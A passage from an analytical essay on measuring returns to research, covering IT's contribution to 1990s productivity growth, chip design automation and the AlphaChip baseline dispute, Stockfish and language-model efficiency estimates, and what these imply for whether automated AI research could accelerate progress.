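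Growth accounting provides a simple explanation for the delay: an input's contribution to output growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of income. In the early 1990s, the stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5% a year but earned only 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. By the late 1990s, the stock was growing by 36% a year and its share was 1.8%, which raised its contribution to about 0.6 points. An input can therefore grow very fast but add little to total growth while its share is small, and the same applies to AI labour in a research budget.

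Oliner and Sichel used this method to break down the productivity revival by source, as did Jorgenson. The table shows how much each source contributed to the speed-up between the first and second halves of the 1990s, in percentage points a year.

| Source of the speed-up | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson |
|---|---|---|
| Using IT: more IT capital per hour worked | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Making IT: higher productivity in the industries that produce it | 0.37 | 0.25 |
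| Other capital per hour worked | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Skills and experience of the workforce | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Higher productivity in the rest of the economy | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Total speed-up in output per hour | 1.05 | 0.92 |

The two studies' results are closer than expected, given that they define the economy and the IT industries differently. Using IT accounts for 44% of the speed-up in productivity growth in one study and 50% in the other, while making IT accounts for 35% and 27%, respectively. Oliner and Sichel's headline figure, that IT explains about two-thirds of the revival, is lower than their column implies because it leaves out chips that went into products other than computers.

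Robert Gordon had reached a different conclusion in 1999. He attributed much of the revival to the economic boom and the rest to a rise of 0.3 points in the underlying trend. He estimated that computer manufacturing accounted for all of that rise, so using computers had apparently contributed nothing. After the government revised the national accounts in October 1999, Gordon's figure for the rise in the trend became 0.5 points, which left 0.2 points for causes other than computer manufacturing.

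Estimates of how much computer hardware contributed to growth depended as much on assumptions as on data. Oliner and Sichel compare their work with a study by Michael Kiley, a colleague at the Federal Reserve, who subtracted adjustment costs, meaning the cost of the disruption when firms install new computers. He found that hardware had reduced growth by 0.27 percentage points a year between 1985 and 1998. Another colleague, Karl Whelan, assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them, and found that hardware had added 0.82 percentage points a year between 1996 and 1998. The periods differ, but Kiley's result is negative mainly because of how he treats adjustment costs.

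Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) found that IT was still contributing to productivity growth after 2004, but less than it had from 1995 to 2004. Byrne (2016) found that correcting errors in the price indices makes this slowdown modestly larger for the economy as a whole, because it raises growth after 2004 but raises growth in 1995–2004 by more. Although the microprocessor index had become less accurate, the United States was also making far fewer computers, so errors in their prices had less effect on the national total.

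### Crediting the maker or the user

The same price indices affect how measured productivity growth is divided between making and using computers, even if nothing else in the economy differs. If statisticians record a better computer as a larger quantity of computer, the improvement counts as productivity in the industry that made it. The firms that buy the computer appear to have more capital, and their measured productivity doesn't change. If statisticians miss the improvement, the buyers appear to produce more from the same capital, and the gain goes into their productivity residual.

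Computers became cheaper partly because the chips inside them did. Oliner and Sichel's version of the dual method subtracts the effect of cheaper chips so that computer makers are not credited with chipmakers' progress. By this measure, productivity in the late 1990s grew by 16% a year in computer manufacturing and 45% a year in chipmaking.

The accounts also don't identify the underlying causes of growth. Firms bought so many computers largely because computers were getting cheaper, so without the progress in making chips, much of the 0.46 points credited to using IT would probably not have happened either. Oliner and Sichel acknowledge that their framework captures only the immediate sources of growth and doesn't model the technical improvements behind the investment.

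Anyone preparing similar accounts for AI research has to make the same decision. An analyst who counts a better coding model as additional AI labour will record more research effort, while one who counts only staff and chips will record the same gain as higher research productivity.

### The price of AI chips

The price-performance of AI chips also depends on how analysts measure performance. They can use peak operations per second or the time a chip takes to train a particular model. These measures can diverge, as clock speed and SPEC scores did, for instance when memory fails to keep up with the processor. Estimates of growth in AI computing capacity, including the 3.3-fold a year given earlier, also depend on the choice of unit.

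Tracking the rent of one type of chip amounts to using a matched-model index, which can stay flat, or rise in a shortage, even as a new generation of chips makes computing cheaper. The price a laboratory pays, including the seller's profit, is the relevant one for measuring research effort. But an analyst measuring productivity in chipmaking has to allow for that profit, because prices understate a chipmaker's improvement when its margins are widening.

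For the hypothetical AI company from the discussion of research effort, the estimate of r depends on which index is used to measure chip prices. The company spends a third of its research budget on staff. In a year, it doubles its staff, its spending on compute rises 2.1-fold and its efficiency triples. If the index shows chip prices falling by 6%, research effort has risen about 2.2-fold and r is about 1.4, whereas a 42% fall would mean that effort has risen about 3-fold and r is about 1.0.

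## Chip design tools: computers that help design computers

Engineers have used electronic design automation (EDA) software to design chips since the late 1960s. The software runs on one generation of chips and helps to design the next, so for more than half a century the chip industry has had the kind of feedback loop that people now expect in AI. *EDA in IBM*, by Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, traces IBM's tools from chips with four circuits to modules with a billion transistors. The industry also tried to measure how much the tools helped.

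### From description to layout

The designer of a modern digital chip writes a description, similar to program code, of how data move between the chip's small storage cells (registers) at each tick of its clock. Engineers call this the register-transfer level, or RTL. Logic synthesis turns the description into a network of gates, circuits of about four transistors that each perform one logical operation. Placement positions the gates and larger blocks on the silicon, and routing draws the wires between them. Verification checks that the chip will do what its designers intended, largely by simulating it before it is manufactured.

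Automation began near the end of this process and moved towards the beginning. Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* describes the 1980s as the decade of placement and routing, when chips gained too many elements for people to position by hand. Synthesis followed closely, and Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) recount in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* how Intel and the University of California, Berkeley, built one of the first industrial synthesis-based design processes in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s, according to EE Journal (2006), software did almost all the work between the RTL description and the finished layout for most digital chips.

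People then spent their time on the remaining work. Simulators had been on sale since the 1980s, but someone still had to decide what to simulate and work out why a test had failed. The semiconductor industry set out its needs for the next 15 years in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The roadmap's chapter *Design* (2001) reports that microprocessor projects had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers.

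### A gap that failed to open

In the 1990s the chip industry worried that its design tools were improving too slowly. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes a "design productivity crisis" in which chip complexity was growing by roughly 60% a year and designers' productivity by only about 20%. At those rates, the work needed to design a leading chip would rise 18-fold in ten years.

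The size of the problem depended heavily on the first figure. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives the 1997 warning as 40% against 20%, which would mean less than a fivefold rise in ten years. Growth of 40% a year is close to the doubling every two years that Moore's law describes.

A company facing such a gap could hire more designers, or it could fill its chips with things that are easy to design, most obviously memory, which repeats one small circuit many times. Kahng's *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* cites a Japanese projection that memory would take up 94% of a chip by 2014 if design effort stayed constant. In that case, transistor counts would have kept rising on schedule, but the chips would have become less useful than the counts implied.

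Foster concludes that the industry never felt the gap. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* credits better design automation and the trade in ready-made circuit blocks, but Siemens sells design software and so has an interest in the first explanation. Evidence on team sizes is mixed. Collett's *The rise and fall of productivity* (2010) reported that teams had been growing steadily because complexity was rising faster than productivity. Ten years later, Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reported a survey in which designs had grown and schedules had shortened while teams stayed about the same size.

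*Trends in Functional Verification*, a presentation by Foster (2017), gives a much higher estimate: design productivity had grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985. Its chart compares the number of transistors produced with the number of electronic engineers. But this counts the transistors in every copy of a chip, so a design that sells ten million copies is counted ten million times. Much of the growth therefore comes from manufacturing and sales, and the chart doesn't show how much faster engineers could design a chip.

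### The chip that would have cost $7.7 billion

The roadmap's design cost model provides a better comparison by estimating what a particular chip would have cost to design without the tools introduced since the early 1990s. The reference chip in the 2001 edition was for a handheld organiser and had three million gates. ITRS put its design cost at about $15 million, against $342 million without the innovations of 1993 to 2001. ITRS's *Design* (2011) uses a larger chip for portable consumer devices, with 48.9 million gates, and puts its hardware design cost at $25.7 million with the later innovations and $7,708 million without them.

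These savings look enormous, but the method behind them is simple:

$$\text{design cost} = \frac{\text{gates in the chip}}{\text{gates per designer-year}} \times \text{yearly cost of a designer and tools}$$

The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated that a designer completed 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001. ITRS's assumptions about pay and software licences imply that each designer cost about $460,000 in 2001. At that cost, the organiser chip takes 33 designer-years and about $15 million to design at the 2001 rate, but would take 750 designer-years and about $346 million at the 1990 rate. The latter cost is within about 1% of the published figure.

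The "without" case assumes the new chip is designed at 1990 productivity. The ratio between the two costs is about 23 because productivity rose from 4,000 to 91,000 gates a year. In the 2011 edition, productivity is 1.2 million gates a year, 300 times the 1990 figure, and the ratio of costs is also 300. Nobody observed a team designing either chip with the old tools, and the dollar figures contain no evidence about the tools beyond the productivity estimates used to calculate them.

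The tools did not save $7.7 billion on this chip, because that figure also assumes that the company would have designed the same chip without them. At 1990 productivity, the 2011 chip would have taken more than 12,000 designer-years, and no company would have put that much work into a chip for a portable device. The company would have designed something simpler, and ITRS itself warns that designs would otherwise have "less valuable content".

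ITRS lists the innovations behind the 300-fold rise and estimates the gain from each. Grouping the innovations by type and multiplying the gains within each group gives a rough breakdown.

| Source of the gain, 1990–2011 | Rise in gates per designer-year |
|---|---|
| Reusing ready-made blocks | 18-fold |
| Software and modelling methods for design and verification | 5-fold |
| Filling chips with many identical processor cores | 2-fold |
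| Engineers able to do every task on a block | 1.6-fold |
| All together | 300-fold |

Only the fivefold gain comes mainly from better design software, and even that gain includes the effect of moving automated placement and routing from chip manufacturers to design teams in 1993. The largest gain comes from reuse. A block shared by ten chips is designed once but counted ten times in gates per designer-year. Reuse saves companies work, but unlike simulating a billion transistors, it doesn't require a faster computer.

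The sources of the gain partly overlap, since tools also help engineers fit a reused block into a new chip. The starting estimates are also uncertain. ITRS mentions that a Japanese working group's estimate of 1999 productivity in designing new circuits was about six times the Gartner/Dataquest figure for that year.

### How much of the return came from the loop

Still, the breakdown allows a rough estimate of how strongly better chips helped chip design. Transistor density grew 35% a year, continuously compounded, or about 1,600-fold between 1990 and 2011. If better software raised designers' output fivefold over the same period, each 1% improvement in chips came with about 0.22% more output per designer. If designers also accounted for half of the spending on chip research, with the rest going to manufacturing technology, the loop through design software added about 0.11% to total research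 effort for each 1% improvement in chips.

This calculation attributes everything programmers did to improve the software to faster computers, which pushes the estimate of 0.11 up. It also leaves out other uses of computers in chip research, such as modelling new manufacturing processes, which pushes it down. A round figure of 0.1 is good enough for an illustration.

The measured returns to chip research, r, were about 5. With a feedback strength θ of 0.1, the relation from the earlier sections gives

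$$\frac{\beta}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{5} + 0.1 = 0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \approx 3.3$$

Without feedback from better chips into design, each doubling of research effort would then have produced only 3.3 doublings of density. The aggregate data fit this case and a return of 5 with no feedback equally well. They also fit much stronger feedback. If better chips had somehow caused the whole 300-fold rise in designers' output, θ would be about 0.39 and the return without feedback about 1.7.

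Choosing between these values would require measuring how better computers affected designers, for instance by giving similar teams the same chip to design with old or new tools. Timing could also help if the whole industry adopted a new tool at once, but Kahng writes that leading-edge methods could take five to seven years to get from publication into production, which would spread the effect of even a very good idea across several generations of chips. He also complains that published descriptions of new design algorithms often lacked the detail needed to replicate or compare them, a problem that was the subject of a dispute he was involved in twenty years later.

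### AlphaChip and its baselines

In June 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that they had trained an AI system to do macro placement, the part of placement that positions a chip's largest blocks, such as its memory arrays. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on every key measure, including power, performance and area. In a follow-up paper, *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021), several of them from Google, called this kind of performance superhuman. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

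AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning. It places the blocks one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and adjusts its choices to improve the score. Calculating how a layout would perform as a real chip takes a long time, so the score is a "proxy cost" that combines estimates of wire length, component crowding and wire congestion.

The dispute is mostly about the methods Google compared its system with. One of the original baselines was simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually accepts fewer of those that make it worse. "Stronger Baselines", a 2022 study from inside Google, claimed that properly implemented annealing beat the new system. Outside researchers, including Kahng, also rebuilt and tested Google's method, and Igor Markov later cross-checked both critiques in a peer-reviewed analysis.

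Anna Goldie and others from the original team replied that the outside test was unfair. They said the researchers had not pre-trained the system on other chips, had used too little computing power, and might have stopped some training runs before they converged. They also objected that the test used older manufacturing technologies than the one Google used, and that the outside researchers' work had not been peer-reviewed. In 2024 the team published an addendum in *Nature* and released a pre-trained version.

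Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to answer these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised to include the 2024 release). They used Google's pre-trained model, added 7-nanometre designs and doubled the recommended length of training. They tested three chip designs in three manufacturing technologies, and completed each layout with a commercial design tool so that they could measure the finished layout as well as the proxy score. The table gives the results for one of the nine cases, a four-core processor called BlackParrot in a 12-nanometre technology, with AlphaChip's wire length and power set to 1.

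| Method | Wire length | Power | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 51 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Human experts | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.11 | under 12 |
| Commercial placement tool | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.3 |

The human experts' layout has the worst proxy cost in this table, but it uses much less wire than AlphaChip's and somewhat less power. Cheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor. Proxy cost was only moderately related to final wire length and power, and almost unrelated to whether signals arrived on time. A system can therefore keep improving its proxy cost without designing better chips.

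Annealing had the best proxy cost in six of the nine cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. However, AlphaChip beat annealing on a measure of total timing errors in six of the nine cases. Google's point about pre-training also had merit. For BlackParrot in an older technology, the pre-trained version needed 31% less wire than a version trained from scratch. On another large design, only the pre-trained version produced a usable layout. But even with pre-training, AlphaChip did not beat the human experts.

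The tests used fewer machines than Google did to collect training data. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes training slower, not worse, and they got slightly better proxy scores than Google's published ones on the one test design Google has released. The original data and some of the code were unavailable as of November 2025, so outsiders can't check whether AlphaChip does better on Google's own chips.

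The choice of baseline matters as much for measuring the feedback loop as it did in the ITRS cost model. The gain from an AI tool is how much better engineers do with it than they would have done with the best alternative. For BlackParrot, a commercial tool that engineers could already buy used a third less wire than AlphaChip and finished in about 20 minutes. AlphaChip might still look like a large advance if the baseline were weak annealing.

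### What a faster part does for the whole

Even an undisputed gain can be small by the time it reaches total research effort. If a task accounts for a share s of the total cost and becomes k times as fast, the total cost falls from 1 to

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

The microprocessor teams of 2001, for example, had two verification engineers for every design engineer, so design took a third of the engineers' time. A tool that doubled the design engineers' speed would have cut total work by a sixth, allowing the same team to complete 20% more projects. If the tool had made design instantaneous, the team could have completed only 50% more, because verification would still have taken the same amount of time. For small improvements, the percentage gain in overall productivity is about the percentage gain in one part's productivity multiplied by that part's share of the cost.

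In the BlackParrot test, the commercial tool's layout used 34% less wire than AlphaChip's, but the finished chip used only 5% less power, since most of the power goes to things that shorter wires don't affect. Macro placement is also a small part of a chip project's schedule. The human experts made each test layout in under 12 hours, while design and verification take months or years. Real projects may repeat the placement many times as the design changes, but an AI system that only saved the experts' time would have little effect on how soon a chip was finished.

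AI systems can also improve the software that trains AI. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. One result was a faster kernel for training Gemini, the company's family of language models. A kernel is a small program that carries out a frequent operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Such a gain is much easier to attribute to AI than a better chip layout, because engineers can time the old and new kernels on the same machine.

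Its effect on research still depends on the kernel's share of computing time. Suppose a kernel takes up 10% of a laboratory's computing time and AI makes it 30% faster. Total computing time falls by 2.3%, so the same chips can run about 2.4% more experiments. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research spending, as at the hypothetical company in the earlier examples, research effort rises by about 1.6%.

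The laboratory could then move on to other kernels. If AI eventually made every kernel 30% faster, research effort would rise by about 19%. That is roughly the size of the one-time boost considered at the start, which would already be hard to detect. This gain would be even harder to see in the trend because it would arrive one kernel at a time.

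## Returns to research in software, from chess engines to language models

Progress across a whole field of software is much harder to measure than the running time of a single kernel. Software has no natural unit of output comparable to the number of transistors on a chip, and a better program may save a lot of computing on one problem and none on another. Research effort is also hard to measure, because companies seldom report research spending by product.

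Researchers avoid the first difficulty by studying programs whose performance anyone can measure on fixed hardware. They estimate research effort from whatever records exist, such as the number of tests run or papers published. Erdil and colleagues did this for five kinds of software, of which chess had by far the best data.

### Stockfish

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that its contributors update frequently, and Erdil and his co-authors measured its progress from 2013 onwards. The program's strength is given in Elo points, which come from the results of games: a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. A chess program also gets stronger on a faster computer, so Erdil and his co-authors could use the Stockfish project's own data on speed and strength to turn Elo points into efficiency:

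$$\text{efficiency gain} = e^{\Delta E/143}$$

Here ΔE is the gain in Elo points. By this formula, a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling computing power, so a version that gains 300 points on the same hardware counts as about eight times as efficient.

Effort here means the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where contributors try out proposed changes to Stockfish. This measure counts experiments rather than people. It also leaves out research done elsewhere, including the earlier work on neural networks that let Stockfish adopt one in 2020, when its efficiency jumped.

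Efficiency grew by an average of 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns to research, r, of about 2.4. Fitting the whole production function to 255 observations gives a much lower r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15), with λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48.

The two answers differ by a factor of almost three because the ratio assumes steady growth. With the fitted exponents, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. If the fit is right, Stockfish beat that rate because it started well below the level its testing could support, and the easy gains came first. The ratio treats this catch-up growth as permanent. The same could have happened with language models, which are also a young technology.

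### What a trend can identify

The ratio needs only two growth rates. A regression also uses the timing of progress, after taking logarithms of the production function:

$$\log\frac{\dot A}{A} = \text{constant} + \lambda \log R - \beta \log A$$

This method fails if efficiency ever stops improving, because growth is then zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Erdil and his co-authors used maximum likelihood for chess. It treats progress as partly random, with occasional jumps, and picks the exponents that make the observed history most probable. Bayesian estimation starts with a wide range of plausible exponents and narrows it using whatever data are available, even a single growth rate.

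None of these methods works well when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially. Log R and log A are then almost perfectly correlated, and a large λ with a large β fits about as well as a small λ with a small β. A correlation of ρ between them multiplies the effective number of observations for telling the exponents apart by 1 − ρ². In the data that Bloom and his co-authors used for the American economy, ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of figures are equivalent to about three independent observations.

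The ratio λ/β can be estimated more reliably, but only if we assume that research effort affects progress. For the American economy, Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that it has no effect (p = 0.13). When they refitted the model to resampled data, 6 of 100 runs gave a negative λ. Values of r calculated from those runs are meaningless, because a negative λ would mean that more research slows progress.

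The Stockfish data were more informative because testing effort tracked efficiency less closely. If testing had no effect, adding it to the model would improve the fit this much by chance about 0.4% of the time. But when Erdil and his co-authors fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and predicted the rest, including testing effort improved the predictions only slightly. They chose 80% so that the fitting data would include the 2020 jump.

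Contributors may also run more tests when the program looks ready to improve, in which case progress partly causes effort. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing effort, but the researchers couldn't find a convincing one. So even the best software series gives an r that is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the direction of causation is somewhat uncertain.

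### One growth rate per field

The other four fields each had a single average growth rate. Efficiency doubled every nine months in computer vision (2012–2022) and every 11 months in reinforcement learning (2015–2019), measured in the latter by how much practice a program needs. It doubled every 6.3 years in linear programming, a standard method for planning problems. Erdil and his co-authors measured effort by counting how many different people had written papers in each field.

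The fourth field is SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. Their doubling time of two years is inferred rather than measured. It combines a claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. SAT solvers have the highest r of all, but that value partly reflects how fast chips improved.

With so little data, only the Bayesian method was usable. Its prior 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.5, and a single growth rate narrowed this to 0.82–2.42 for computer vision. The separate exponents remained very uncertain, with β ranging from 0.22 to 4.05.

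*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the same method with counts of papers and added language models. Ho is also one of Erdil's co-authors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compared several of the published estimates and calculated the interval for chess from its standard error. The table adds the rest of Erdil's fields. The chess interval is 95%, and the others are 90%.

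| Field | Measure of effort | Source | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Tests per day | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Authors | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Authors | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
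| Language models | Papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only the intervals for language models and SAT solvers exclude 1. All the intervals also depend on the model being right and on tests, authors or papers being a fair measure of effort. Chess has the best data and the lowest r, but the data come from one program, which isn't enough to tell whether better data would lower the other estimates too.

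### If AI did all the research

If AI supplied all the research effort using a fixed stock of chips, and that effort grew in proportion to efficiency, progress would keep speeding up if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's exponents for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency, $A$, is then proportional to $A^{0.39}$, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months.

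That figure depends on λ − β as well as on r, and the data hardly constrain the difference. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, the figure rises from 17 months to about 44.

Another problem is that the published estimates for AI use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on inference efficiency. More efficient training produces better AI researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many average researchers a better one is worth.

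AI doesn't yet supply all the research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026. They accept the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires rθ > 1, where θ is the strength of the link from better AI back to research effort. θ would have to exceed 0.53 if r is 1.89, and 0.79 if r is 1.26. With the chess value of r, even a θ of 1 would be too low.

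Full automation might not bring θ to 1 either, because research also needs chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. If so, doubling AI labour on the same chips raises effort by only 26%, θ is a third, and r has to exceed 3. None of their central estimates of r is that high, and for language models 3 is close to the top of the interval. If AI labour can't substitute for experiments at all, a fixed stock of chips limits progress whatever r is.

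### Eth and Davidson's case

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident in their Forethought paper on the software intelligence explosion. They divide the growth of efficiency in several fields by the growth of effort and, according to Tadepalli's comparison, get values of r from 1 to 4. With most values in that range, progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research, so they also consider what else might stop the acceleration.

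They consider two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the large amount of computing power often needed to test ideas. They answer that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient. If software keeps improving, the same chips can run more experiments and finish each training run sooner, so both bottlenecks ease as progress speeds up. They conclude that a runaway loop is plausible even with no additional chips.

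This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. It may fail if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training in the same proportion, so a company that used the savings to train more capable models would also need larger experiments to improve them. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider the evidence unsettled. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

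Eth and Davidson's range for r doesn't independently confirm the figures in the table. Davidson and Tom Houlden say in a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu (another of Erdil's co-authors) and colleagues. Eth and Davidson's greater confidence therefore comes mainly from their arguments about bottlenecks. The follow-up's central value for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

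### Why better statistics won't settle it

Ho and Whitfill look at much the same numbers and conclude that data of this kind can't settle the question. A large part of the problem is measuring research effort. A count of papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which drew heavily on work in computer vision. But adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of research that has nothing to do with language.

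They therefore tried a second measure, built from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. In continuously compounded terms, staff grew by 0.85 a year, spending on compute by 1.3 and efficiency by 1.1. With compute weighted at 0.67, this gives

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Counting staff alone would give an r of about 1.3, so including compute moves r across the threshold. The exact weight given to compute matters less. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute implies a weight of 0.59, and a fuller accounting gives about 0.75, but r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across that range. Prices matter more, because the growth figure of 1.3 measures spending. If compute also got 30% cheaper every year, as in the earlier examples of a hypothetical company, effort grew faster than that figure and r was only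 about 0.8.

Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips also understates the research effort, because the company uses ideas from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. But ideas from outside the large companies may be less useful if they don't work at the scale of the largest models.

Measures of progress have similar problems. Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate for language models, so they assume that efficiency grew steadily, although reasoning models may have sped up that growth. Compute was also growing quickly throughout. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that some algorithms, such as the transformer, save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the gains credited to research may therefore have needed the additional chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Most estimates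 also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of software tools, and including those could raise r.

The production function itself may not hold for an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately, even though experiments take time to run. It also represents better AI as more researchers, but Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

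They propose experiments instead. One set would vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much of the progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely, though AI might also be able to improve the data. Another experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare their discoveries. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

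Assigning compute budgets at random would remove the main weakness of the historical data, because nobody's compute would depend on how promising their work looked. The results would show how much compute adds to research at today's level of knowledge, which is close to what the weight of 0.67 is meant to measure. They would be much less useful for estimating β, because ideas get harder to find over many doublings of efficiency and an experiment might last only a few months. Testing algorithms at the largest scale would also take as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it.

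## Training efficiency of language models: what is left after compute

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the returns to research at OpenAI assumes that language models become about three times as efficient to train every year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If OpenAI's research effort grew as Ho and Whitfill assume, r would be about 1 with the lowest estimate and 3.6 with the highest. Any choice about how to weight staff and compute changes r far less.

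The estimates conflict partly because they measure different things. Most of them are also residuals, and growth in computing power can end up in the residual in more than one way.

### From scores to efficiency

Gains in training efficiency are easy to calculate when two models have the same score. Suppose one company trained a model in January 2023 with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and another matched its score in January 2025 with 10²³. Efficiency would have risen tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

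Leading developers rarely spend money on matching an old score, though. They train larger models that score higher, so an analyst has to work out how much of the improvement came from the additional compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$C = k \ln T + b$$

T is training compute, and C is capability on a single scale built from 38 benchmarks using the same method as the ECI. The slope k determines how much capability rises for a given percentage increase in compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. If we write A for $e^{b/k}$, the formula becomes $C = k \ln(A \cdot T)$, so capability still depends on efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute.

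Estimating k is the hard part because compute and algorithms improved together, so a regression across all models can't easily separate their effects on the scores. Ho and colleagues therefore look at families of models that a developer trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each, and the average slope was 0.168.

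Suppose the company in January 2025 instead used 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as the 2023 model, and scored 1.0 higher, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The tenfold increase in compute explains 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, of that gain. The other 0.61 counts as the effect of better algorithms. Getting that 0.61 from compute alone would have taken a further increase of about 38-fold ($e^{0.61/0.168}$), so efficiency rose 38-fold in two years, or about 6-fold a year.

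The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on the slope. With LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20, the same two models imply a gain of about 4-fold a year, and with LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 they imply about 20-fold. A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways, because compute then explains less of the improvement and matching the rest would take more compute.

For real frontier models, Ho and colleagues get a central estimate of 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. They don't know why the LLaMA 3.1 slope is so low and are suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

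### Pretraining or the whole process

The most cited figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they related how well each one predicts text to its size and the amount of text it was trained on, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. Tadepalli reports that, by their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

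This figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and use software tools. Benchmark scores reflect these later stages, which is one reason the newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a 3.5-fold gain a year from the length of tasks that models can complete. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a February 2026 article by Ho for Epoch AI cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts the rate for the whole development process at 10-fold.

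Some of the additional gain isn't training efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. But these models use much more inference compute per answer. An analyst who divides benchmark performance by training compute alone will mistake gains from the extra inference compute for better algorithms.

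### Frontier and catch-up progress

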